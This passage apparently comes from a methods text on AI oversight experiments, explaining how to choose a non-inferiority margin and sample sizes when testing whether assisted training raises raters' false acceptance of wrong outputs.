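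To support a claim that assistance keeps pace, the experimenter has to choose a margin before collecting data. The margin is the largest rise in false acceptance that would be too small to matter. The results support the claim if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the margin. The lower end doesn't matter, because a fall in false acceptance would be welcome. An interval that includes both zero and the margin is inconclusive.

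The margin should reflect the harm that accepted errors cause. If a policy is correct on 90% of outputs, a 5-point rise in false acceptance adds five accepted errors per 1,000 outputs. That might be tolerable for homework help but not for software that controls medical equipment.

Narrow margins require many verdicts and training runs. If the true rate is 30% for both policies, showing with 80% power that the rise is below 5 points takes about 1,320 independent verdicts on wrong outputs per policy. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, it also takes at least eight training runs from the same starting model, even with unlimited ratings. Zhang could use a margin of 1.5 points when comparing weak and strong test suites because automatic tests judged every program. With human raters and a handful of runs, a margin of about 10 points is more realistic, and the experimenter should then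 conclude that the rise is probably smaller than 10 points but that a rise of 5 points remains possible.
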